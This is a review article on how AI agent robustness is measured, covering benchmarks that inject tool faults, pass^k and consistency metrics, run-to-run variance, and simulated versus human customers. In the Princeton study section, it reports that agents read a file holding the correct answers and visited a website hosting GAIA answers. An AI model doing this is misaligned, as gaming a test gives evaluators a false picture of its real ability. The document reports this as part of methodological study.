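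Silent faults caused by far the largest losses. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write the corrupted responses and told it to make errors that common sense alone could expose. Examples include negative counts, an update dated before the record was created, and the wrong time zone for Beijing. Many of the errors must have been detectable, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate with silent transient faults rose from 7% to 43% when the prompt warned about faults. The low scores are therefore at least partly due to agents not checking responses unless told to.

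### Model size and fault tolerance

Zhu and colleagues also report that fault tolerance improves with scale 3.66 times more slowly than basic task success. For the six open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), they fitted straight lines to clean success and recovery rate against the logarithm of model size. For every tenfold increase in parameters, clean success rose by 17.85 percentage points and the recovery rate by 4.88, a ratio of 3.66.

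Six models are too few to support a figure that precise. They also come from four model families, so differences in training could account for much of what looks like an effect of size. Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-397B are easier to compare because they belong to the same family. The larger model has about eleven times as many parameters, but under the standard prompt the two had nearly identical clean success rates, and both had average recovery rates of about 30%. The evidence is stronger for the broader observation that a high clean score doesn't guarantee good recovery, because the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show it directly.

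### Faults at random

Other benchmarks make each tool call fail with a set probability. In ReliabilityBench, this probability depends on a fault intensity, λ. At λ = 0.2, 15–20% of calls fail. Gupta's "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts when the tester changes the wording of the task at level ε and injects tool faults at level λ.

Gupta defined four intensities but ran only 0 and 0.2, on 20 tasks with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. At 0.2, reliability fell by 7.5% for ReAct, a simple agent design that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and by 10% for Reflexion, which also reviews its own failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 explicit faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Gupta suggests that self-reflection may amplify the effects of faults, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

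*ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,040 tasks generated from a library of 30 programming interfaces. Each tool call has a base success probability of 0.8, and failed calls return one of five error types, such as a timeout or invalid input. The agent has ten conversational turns. If failures are independent, one retry resolves 80% of them and two resolve 96%, so agents can do well on this benchmark simply by repeating failed calls.

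ResiliBench mainly compares prompts. Seven models averaged 51.4% with basic task information and 62.1% with a detailed plan that the researchers had optimised for unreliable tools. The researchers also deliberately damaged the plans, for instance by removing or reordering steps. Agents with a damaged plan still averaged 54.3%, slightly more than those with no plan, although Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 60.1% with the good plan to 20.0%. Ao and colleagues don't report a run with perfect tools, so we can't tell how much the tool failures themselves lowered the scores.

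Bench2Robust keeps the random faults but adds control over what the agent must do to recover. Each episode belongs to one of three scenarios: retrying can work, the agent must switch tools, or the task can no longer be completed. In addition, 40% of calls to working tools return one of six explicit or three silent faults, with at most two in a row from the same tool. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks. Scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. They didn't score the episodes that couldn't be completed, because the graders borrowed from other benchmarks give no credit for stopping.

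All these tests may make retrying look safer than it is. In ToolMaze, ReliabilityBench and Bench2Robust, a call that returns an explicit error has not run, so repeating it does no harm. In production, a payment can go through just before the connection times out, and an agent that retries may charge the customer twice. A careful agent would first check whether the payment had succeeded, but these benchmarks give it no reason to.

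### Noise and legitimate change in Gaia2

A tool that returns something new isn't necessarily faulty, since the world may have changed. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on both faulty tools and changes in the world, using a simulated smartphone where events continue while the agent works. In one adaptability task, the agent arranges to view a property with the user's friend and must update the calendar if she proposes another time. Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking had the best score on the adaptability tasks, 42.1%.

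The noise tests rerun ordinary scenarios with random tool failures, altered tool interfaces and irrelevant events such as spam. *ARE* (2025), which describes the underlying simulator, gives the defaults as a 10% chance of tool failure and ten random events a minute. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 35.4%, and most models scored below 20%.

Noise accounts for only part of these low scores, because the scenarios are hard even without it. GPT-5 averaged about 48% on the original versions of the five kinds of scenario used in the noisy set. If the noisy set contains equal shares of each kind, noise lowered GPT-5's score by about 13 points. By the same estimate, Kimi-K2 lost only about two points, from 21% to 19%. These models date from 2025, so the absolute scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

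### Finding the fault or fixing it

An agent can fail because it doesn't recognise a fault or because it doesn't know what to do about it. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tried to separate these causes with a benchmark called ToolBench-X. It has 1,106 tasks, each with one of five hazards:

- documentation that no longer matches the tool
- arguments that go missing on the way to the tool
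- crashes and timeouts
- results in an unexpected format
- sources that disagree

Every task keeps at least one route to the original answer, and the researchers checked these routes both by program and by hand.

The best of twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, compared with 45.3% for GPT-5.4 and 41.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Unexpected formats were the easiest hazard, with an average of 58%, and missing arguments were among the hardest.

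To find out what held the agents back, Tian and colleagues tested five models on 200 of the tasks. With clean tools, the models scored roughly 35 to 50 points higher. The researchers then gave a second chance to agents that had failed. Ten more rounds of interaction raised scores by only 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a brief explanation of what was wrong with the tools raised them by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, reached 53.5% with more rounds and 77.5% with the explanation.

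The extra rounds rule out the possibility that the explanation helped only by giving agents another try. For most of these failures, then, the agent could recover once it knew the problem. The agents' first reactions fit this. After a failed call, they usually called the same tool again, but the models that did so most often were not consistently better or worse than the others. Retrying helps with a timeout but not with an argument that the software drops every time.

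### Wrong values that look right

ToolMaze includes only silent faults that common sense can expose. Suppose instead that the shop's inventory tool works, but the price tool returns last month's $13 for a lamp that now costs $15. The agent orders the right 28 lamps and emails the supplier a total of $364, which is $56 too low. Thirteen dollars is an ordinary price for a lamp, so the agent can't detect the error from the price tool's response alone. It would need a second source, a date on the record or some other reason to doubt the price.

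tianpan.co argues that testers should build a library of exactly such plausible errors, and Bench2Robust includes stale values among its silent faults. These tests can show a company how much damage an outdated price list would do. But if the agent has only one price tool and the record has no date, it has no more reason for doubt than with the false baggage record in AgentNoiseBench. The fault then lies with the tool or the people who designed the system, and counting the failure against the agent would blur the comparison between models.

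The agent is more to blame for a mistake when checking would have been easy and the mistake could be expensive. If one price in 100 is $2 too low, checking the price before ordering 28 lamps prevents an average error of 56 cents. Before an order for 10,000 lamps, the same check prevents an average error of $200. A fair test would provide a second source and make clear how much is at stake. As with clarifying questions, it would also count unnecessary checks on tasks with no injected failures. But a second source doesn't guarantee success. When sources disagreed in ToolBench-X, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right answer in only 31% of tasks.

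### Injected and real failure rates

Most of these tests make tools fail more often than the available production data suggest they do. Datadog (2026), a company that sells monitoring software, reports that about 5% of requests to AI models fail in production, and that capacity limits cause nearly 60% of those failures. If faults are independent, the rates compare as follows:

| Setting | Calls that fail | Five-call tasks with at least one fault |
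|---|---|---|
| Requests to AI models in production | about 5% | 23% |
| Gaia2, noise tests | 10% | 41% |
| ReliabilityBench at λ = 0.2 | 15–20% | 56–67% |
| ResiliBench | 20% | 67% |
| Bench2Robust | 40% | 92% |

The comparison is rough because Datadog counted calls to models, while the benchmarks disturb calls to tools. A company's internal database may fail far less than 5% of the time, while an abandoned public service fails every time. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that many of the real programming interfaces in ToolBench, an older benchmark, no longer worked. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected 1,196 failure records from GitHub and found that they were concentrated in execution, tools and infrastructure, but such records can't give a failure rate because they don't show how many calls succeeded.

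A high injected failure rate helps produce many failures quickly, and Chen and colleagues describe theirs as an intentionally severe stress test. But the rate can change which model looks better. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a Llama model and a Qwen model both succeeded about 20% of the time when few calls failed. When 40% of calls failed, Llama's success rate dropped to 8% while Qwen's stayed at 18–20%.

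ToolMaze places a fault in every disturbed task rather than setting a fault rate per call. Its scores therefore estimate how often an agent fails once a fault has occurred, and a company would need to combine them with its own fault rates to predict overall success. ToolMaze tasks take about seven calls on average, so if 5% of calls met an explicit transient fault, about 30% of tasks would contain one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall success rate would fall from 77% to about 69%. Silent faults in one call per 1,000 would lower it by only half a percentage point. They would have to affect nearly 2% of calls to lower it as much as the explicit faults do.

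It is hard to establish whether real tools return wrong values that often, because monitoring software counts errors and a silent fault doesn't produce one. Success rates also don't show how much harm each kind of failure does. After an unresolved timeout, the manager is likely to notice that no lamps are on order, but after a silent fault the first sign of a problem may be the delivery of 45 lamps.

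## Measuring robustness and comparing which perturbations do most harm

Robustness is how well an agent's score holds up when conditions change. It differs from consistency, which is how often the agent gets the same result when nothing changes, and an agent can have one without the other. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with scores for 15 agents, the agent with the highest robustness score, 0.99, also has the lowest score for consistent outcomes, 0.55. Perturbations barely changed its overall success rate, but it often passed a task on one attempt and failed it on another.

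### Four measures

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relative degradation | (clean − perturbed) / clean | A fall from 80% to 60% is a loss of 25% |
| Clamped ratio | min(perturbed / clean, 1) | A fall from 80% to 60% gives 0.75, and a rise from 80% to 84% gives 1 instead of 1.05 |
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)² for each task, averaged over tasks | Four successes in five runs: p = 0.8, which gives 0.36 |
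| pass^k | Chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks | A 90% chance per attempt gives 0.9⁸, or 43%, for eight successes in a row |

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. Outcome consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails consistently can therefore score well. For example, the least accurate agent on the tracker completes 16.7% of tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80. pass^k gives credit only for success, so it is closer to what a customer cares about.

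Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, they estimate pass^k as the number of ways to pick k of the c successful runs divided by the number of ways to pick k of all n runs. With four successes in five runs and k = 2, that is 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the success rate of 0.8 gives 64%, but that method overestimates pass^k on average.

An agent's average success rate doesn't determine its pass^k. An agent with a 90% chance of completing every task has a pass^8 of 43%, while one that always completes nine tasks in ten and never completes the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. GPT-4o averaged about 61% on the τ-bench retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have completed some tasks nearly every time.

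Chatbots aren't fully consistent even on easy questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4%.

### How chance can pass for fragility

Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of completing each of 25 tasks, and a perturbation has no effect. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 25), or about 9 points, and the standard error of the difference between the clean and perturbed scores is about 13 points. In roughly one comparison in five, the perturbed score would be at least 12 points lower by chance.

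Clamping the ratio at 1 makes this worse. Lucky and unlucky swings would otherwise roughly cancel over many comparisons, but after clamping, a lucky swing counts as "no change" while an unlucky one still counts in full. In this example the clamped ratio would average about 0.93, so a harmless perturbation would seem to lower the agent's score by 7%.

Choosing which results to look at can also make an agent seem more fragile than it is. If a tester perturbs only the tasks that the agent passed in one clean run, the agent will fail 30% of them the second time even if the perturbation has no effect. And if the tester tries 12 harmless perturbations once each on the 25 tasks, the agent's lowest score will be about 15 points below its true success rate, on average. A ranking of perturbations based on one model and one run per task will therefore nearly always include one that looks very harmful,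 even if none are.

### Pairing and repetition

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of error. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question. Data noise arises because a benchmark contains only one sample of questions, and another sample might have been easier. The total variance is the sum of the variances from these two sources.

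A paired design, which compares clean and perturbed versions of the same tasks, removes much of the data noise, because a hard task is usually hard in both versions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the prediction noise. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The smallest difference an unpaired comparison can detect between them is about 11 points. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

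A small test that runs each task only once with the perturbation and once without it can reliably detect only large effects. A standard sign test ignores the tasks whose result stayed the same and checks whether the rest changed mostly in one direction. With 25 tasks, the result reaches the usual 5% significance level only if the agent fails at least six tasks that it passed without the perturbation and passes none that it had failed, a fall of 24 percentage points in its success rate.

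Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary when the same evaluation is repeated on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They ran three models with two kinds of agent software, ten times per configuration, for a total of 60,000 runs. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of ten identical evaluations differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, completed 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It completed 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five.

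Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token, did not remove the variation. Small differences in how servers round numbers and batch requests can change an early token, and the agent then takes different steps. The 2026 paper *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites a power analysis in which detecting a 2-point gain on these 500 tasks takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36.

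### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran the broadest of these comparisons, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were GAIA's 165 public validation questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after an audit for grading errors.

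Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

- **Wording.** GPT-4o wrote five casual paraphrases of each instruction, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. One of their examples is "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
- **Faults.** Each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, usually a timeout, a server error, a rate limit or a lost connection.
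- **Format.** The tools returned the same information in another form, such as "flightNumber" for "flight_number" and "2:00 PM" for "14:00:00".

They also asked each agent how confident it was in its result, and used a language model to judge whether it had broken rules such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. They used all this to compute twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and they report safety separately.

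Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Newer models' stated confidence matched their actual success rates more closely, but on GAIA it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Newer models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount.

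Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied their order more. The researchers see this as a sign of unstable planning. Part of the gap is built into the measures, though, because runs with the same mix of actions can differ in sequence, but runs with the same sequence can't differ in mix.

The clamped ratios on Princeton's tracker show which changes did most harm:

| Change | Average of 15 agents | Range |
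|---|---|---|
| Injected faults | 0.97 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Format changes | 0.95 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Rewording | 0.86 | 0.76–0.96 |

Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since agents cope with real technical failures but do worse when a task is reworded. Rewording did most of its damage on GAIA, while most leading models lost little on τ-bench. The researchers suggest that a reworded airline request still leads to one of a few valid sequences of tool calls, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different web search.

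The result for faults is much weaker than the 20% fault rate implies. According to the published pseudocode, the software around the agent retries a failed call up to three times before reporting the failure to the agent. The retries succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, so the agent sees a failure in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 of calls, or about 2%. An agent that made ten calls would see a fault in about one task in five, and calling the tool again would nearly always work. The high scores therefore show that agents tolerate rare, brief errors, but they are little evidence of how agents would handle an outage.

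The rewording result has a different weakness, which is that some paraphrases may have lost a detail that the answer depends on. The only filter the researchers describe removes leftover formatting and texts shorter than ten characters. Such faulty paraphrases can't be very common, however, because all agents received the same stored paraphrases and one agent with 71% accuracy lost only 5% of its score.

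### Corrections to the study

The researchers corrected the outcome-consistency formula after four readers independently reported an error. The original version divided the sample variance of a task's results by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at success rate p, and subtracted the result from 1. But the sample variance includes a correction factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. With five runs, any task with mixed results came out at 1 − 1.25, or −0.25, which the formula set to zero, so an agent that succeeded four times got the same score as one that succeeded three times.

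The new formula divides the observed variance, p(1 − p), by 0.25, the largest variance that any pass-or-fail task can have:

1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

Four successes in five runs now score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The new version describes only the observed runs, not long-run behaviour, so it scores erratic agents too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time in the long run should score 0, but with five runs it will average 0.20, because five attempts can't split evenly.

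They also closed three leaks in the GAIA software. The agent could open a directory containing a file with the correct answer. The paths of attached files included the benchmark's name, which revealed to the agent that it was taking a test. And the agent often went straight to a website that hosted the GAIA answers. Such leaks inflate accuracy and could also distort measured robustness, since an agent that looks up the answer has less need to understand a reworded question. The team fixed ordinary bugs too, including a missing software component that had made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

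The final version added newer models, and the main finding held. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

### Would enough capability make these measures redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers can't count on higher accuracy alone to make agents reliable. Perfect accuracy would bring reliability, since a model that succeeded at everything would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence every time. But current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

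Two agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently. Suppose each completes 60% of its attempts. One always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100, so a company can assign it those tasks and give the rest to people. The other has a 60% chance of completing each task. The first agent has an outcome consistency of 1, and the second has 0.04.

However, the tracker's data partly support the objection. Across the 15 agents, the rank correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.88. Some of this correlation is built into the scoring. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, so an agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. A review on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, raises the related concern that if the measures are correlated, averaging them counts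 the same quality more than once.

Robustness to rewording is the clearest exception. The four most accurate agents average 0.87 on it and the four least accurate average 0.86. So far, more capable agents have been barely more robust to rewording, which a single reliability score obscures.

### Three studies, three answers

Other researchers reach different conclusions about which changes matter most. Wang and colleagues conclude from AgentNoiseBench that noise from tools does more harm than noise from users. They argue that a model can repair a badly written request from its general knowledge of language, but can't deduce the contents of a database if the tool gives it false or missing data. Averages over the 25 model configurations they list show how far this holds:

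| Benchmark | Clean | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| VitaBench (everyday services such as food delivery) | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

On τ²-bench, tool noise was worse for every configuration. On VitaBench, user noise did at least as much damage in 11 of the 25.

Xu and colleagues find with AgentPerturb that which perturbations do the most harm depends on the task environment. On APEX-Agents, which consists of professional work, changes to the agent's procedures did the most damage, and redundant information hurt more than missing or incorrect information. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other change. This comparison covers only five of the ten models, so a gap of less than about ten points between two kinds of change on Toolathlon could be due to chance.

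### Do the studies disagree because they inject different things?

The three studies use the same words for very different disturbances. The faults in the Princeton study are mostly errors that disappear on a retry. AgentNoiseBench uses content that a search process tuned to do harm. AgentPerturb makes a single edit to the agent's instructions or tool descriptions and does not change the tools' results.

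This explains much of the disagreement about tools. Agents in the Princeton study almost never had to work without a tool they needed. In ToolMaze, which directly varied how long errors lasted, most models' performance fell far more when explicit errors were permanent than when they cleared on a second call, though some models did considerably worse even with the temporary errors.

In AgentNoiseBench, outright execution failures were the most harmful kind of tool noise, which suggests that obvious errors can do more harm than misleading content. The paper's breakdown by noise type is unreliable, but this result would make sense if the failures persisted when the agent tried again. The paper doesn't state whether a second call would have worked.

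AgentPerturb offers some evidence that misleading content is dangerous. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered the success rate by 21 points, while removing a tool lowered it by only 5. A missing tool is easy to notice, but a misdescribed one still runs without an error. However, each group contained only 19 edits, so the difference comes from three tasks.

Wang and colleagues tuned both the user noise and the tool noise in AgentNoiseBench, so tuning alone can't explain why tool noise did more harm. Unsolvable tasks might explain it, if altered tool responses left the agent no fair way to succeed more often than altered requests did.

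The studies disagree less about user-side perturbations than they appear to. In customer service, both the Princeton study and AgentNoiseBench find that perturbing the user's side of the conversation lowers most leading models' performance only slightly. The Princeton study's large losses come from GAIA, where the agent receives one question and has nobody to ask. Toolathlon's large losses come from deleting information, which is a more serious change than rewording. Differences in the perturbations explain much of the disagreement, but the kind of task matters too, and none of the three studies varies both while holding everything else fixed.

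### An experiment that would decide it

A matched experiment would damage the same piece of information in different places. Suppose a booking agent needs a travel date. In half the tasks the date comes from the customer's message, and in the other half a tool reads it from a saved itinerary. The tester then makes the date awkwardly worded, missing, or wrong but contradicted by other evidence. In every case, the agent can recover the correct date in one more step, by asking the customer or calling the tool again. A further set of conditions would make the damage permanent in both places, and the agent should then stop.

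The tester also needs a way to confirm that each edit leaves the task unchanged. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) proposes a contract that a program can check. For an invoice, the contract protects the amount, currency and payee. Replacing a note on the invoice or disabling one of several payment routes leaves the task the same, but changing the payee creates a different task.

The same agents would do this in at least two environments, such as customer service and open web research, with repeated clean runs to show how much scores vary by chance. For an agent that succeeds about 70% of the time, detecting a 5-point difference between two conditions takes roughly 1,300 runs per condition, such as ten runs on each of 130 tasks. That is expensive but feasible, since Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs.

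If tool and user perturbations did equal damage once both were equally easy to repair, the disagreement would have come mainly from the perturbations each study injected. If tool perturbations still did more damage in both customer service and web research, that would support Wang and colleagues' argument that agents depend on tools for facts they can't reconstruct. If the order reversed between the two environments, Xu and colleagues would be right that each environment needs its own test.

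## How simulated users differ from real ones

In τ-bench and most other tests where an agent can ask for missing information, a language model plays the customer. If the model explains itself better than real customers do, the agent's score will be too high. In 2026, two research teams checked for this by having people play the customer instead. Other teams have tried to make simulators behave more like people, but this hasn't always made the tests more accurate.

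### How a language model plays a customer

The tester gives the model that plays the user a set of instructions that the agent can't see. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reprints the instructions for a τ-bench customer called Yusuf Rossi. He wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no clicky keyboard is also full-size and backlit, he wants to exchange only the thermostat. The instructions also give his order number and describe his personality as "detail-oriented". The model reads all this and the conversation so far, then writes his next message. The conversation ends at a maximum length, or earlier if the model writes a stop signal.

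Simulators save much human time. Participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study needed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that pace, running τ-bench's 165 tasks once would take about 26 hours of people's time, and measuring pass^8 requires running them eight times. A simulator can hold all these conversations at once. It also gives every agent a customer with the same goal and the same underlying model, although the customer's exact words still vary from run to run.

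### 451 people in the simulator's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared how 451 adults in the United States and 31 language models played the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups of human participants each covered every task once, which produced 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

The simulators were more polite than people and rarely wrote very short messages. For example:

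| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a politeness marker such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which simulated customers volunteer information early and stay cooperative when the agent makes mistakes. Other researchers had trained four of the models to imitate people. The agent did worse with these than with real people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following complicated instructions.

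The human participants may also have been easier to handle than real customers. A language model screened out conversations in which participants hadn't followed their instructions or had answered the final survey carelessly. In a trial on 51 conversations, it rejected 15, including six that a human reviewer would have kept. If the screen removed confused participants more often than others, the true gap between simulators and people is larger than the published one.

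### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues summarise each simulator's similarity to people in a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. Four of the scores cover behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. For a behaviour with rate M in the simulator and H in people, the score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

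GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness and only 7 for short messages. The fifth score measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

The sixth is 100 × (1 − calibration error), where the calibration error shows how far the agent's success rates with the simulator differ from those with people. The researchers group tasks by difficulty and compute

calibration error = w₁|s₁ − h₁| + w₂|s₂ − h₂| + …

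Here w is a group's share of the tasks, s is the agent's success rate with the simulator, and h is its success rate with people. The direction of each difference doesn't affect the result, so an overestimate on easy tasks can't cancel an underestimate on hard ones.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably more human-like. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the small model GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

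Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had completed their task. Participants said yes in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic grader marked as failures. Some of these grades may still be right, since a customer can be pleased with a refund that company policy forbids. But even a simulator that predicted τ-bench scores perfectly would be a poor guide to whether customers think the agent completed their task.

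### One return, two customers

Zhou and colleagues published excerpts from two conversations for a retail task in which the customer wants to return an air purifier. A participant played the customer in one and GPT-4o in the other. GPT-4o's side took three messages. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, GPT-4o gave both in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. The agent found the order at once, and GPT-4o then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message and thanked the agent.

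The participant answered the same question with just "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent's attempt to verify the account failed, so it had to ask again, and the participant replied with a username and the postcode. When the agent asked which order contained the air purifier, the participant wasn't sure. The return took eight messages. The agent had to recover from a failed lookup and help the customer identify the order, neither of which GPT-4o's conversation required. (Both customers had given the same name and postcode, so the failed lookup may have been chance and not a result of the terse wording.)

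If the participant had confidently named the wrong order, the agent would have opened it and found no air purifier. A good agent would then search the customer's other orders and ask for confirmation before returning anything. A poor one might say that the customer never bought an air purifier, or return whatever the named order contains. GPT-4o wrote that it didn't know the order number, so its conversation couldn't show how the agent would handle a wrong one.

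### Differences by difficulty and by speaker

Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent throughout and had four models play the customer in all 115 τ-bench retail tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore raise an agent's score by about nine points just by changing the simulated customer.

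To choose tasks for their human study, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer. They picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in these 18 tasks, with about 40 people in most groups.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants and 50% of the time with the simulator. The calibration error was much larger than this difference, at 15.1 percentage points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulator runs.

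The simulator underestimates success on the hardest tasks partly because of how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs. If the same simulator ran those tasks again, some would succeed, just as they did with people. But this can't explain the overestimate on the moderate tasks. Their simulated success rate of 60% was already slightly below the average for all retail tasks, so a rerun would be more likely to raise it than lower it. There are only three tasks at each level, though, so a different selection could give different gaps.

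The errors also varied between groups of speakers. For participants aged 18 to 34, the results were:

| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Differences in success between countries were not significant. The calibration errors for individual countries are also uncertain, because with about 27 conversations per difficulty level, even a perfect simulator would show an error of around 5 points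 by chance.

The simulated average of 50% is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but too high for every other group. A company that tested only with this simulator would not see that its agent served some customers much worse than others.

Simulated and human conversations also failed for different reasons. In a review of 45 failed conversations of each kind, the researchers blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the customer for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A developer who reads only simulated failures will see many agent mistakes but too few customer misunderstandings. Some of the human errors may be peculiar to the study, because a participant can overlook part of the instruction sheet. A real customer knows what they want but may not have the order number to hand.

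### Do the two studies conflict?

Zhou and colleagues report that most simulators make agents look better than they are, while Seshadri and colleagues report errors in both directions. These findings are compatible because the first concerns the overall average and the second concerns tasks of different difficulty. In Seshadri and colleagues' US data, the simulator also overstated the agent's average success by about 5 points. Zhou and colleagues don't report the direction of the error by difficulty, so their results don't show whether simulators underestimate agents' success on the hardest tasks.

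The sizes of the gaps are hard to compare because the studies used agents two generations apart, and one used 165 tasks from two domains while the other used 18 from one. Seshadri and colleagues also removed personality descriptions from the instructions, while Zhou and colleagues kept them.

The studies appear to disagree about how much simulators write. Zhou and colleagues describe them as too verbose, while Seshadri and colleagues found similar averages, 13.4 words per message for the simulator and between 11 and 15 for each group of people. But averages can hide the difference. A customer who alternates between 2 words and 24 has the same average as one who always writes 13, but gives the agent much less information in half of the messages. The studies agree that simulators are more polite than people. Seshadri and colleagues' simulator used politeness markers in 39.2% of its messages,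 about twice the human rate.

### Profiles from real conversations

Telling a model to act as a more difficult user can make it less realistic overall. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors on 50 tasks. It became less polite, as they intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people do. Its User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

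*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes "directive amplification", in which models playing customers exaggerate personality instructions. Told that it was "extremely distraught", Llama 3-70b added stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o just wrote that it was really upset. The same instruction therefore creates a different test depending on which model plays the customer. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with τ-bench's personality instructions and 514 without them. When the researchers removed these instructions, the agent's average success on retail tasks rose from 61.4% to 68.4%.

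RealUserSim replaces invented personalities with profiles of 7,275 real people from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Each profile is a list of commands with examples from the person's own messages. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation. The examples show the model how strongly to apply each command.

To test the profiles, the researchers simulated 600 real conversations again and had GPT-4o judge whether each simulated user matched the original on five dimensions. The average match rate rose from 24.2% without profiles to 45.3% with them. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without profiles, which raises both averages. On the other four dimensions, which cover style and behaviour, the average rose from about 7% to 33%.

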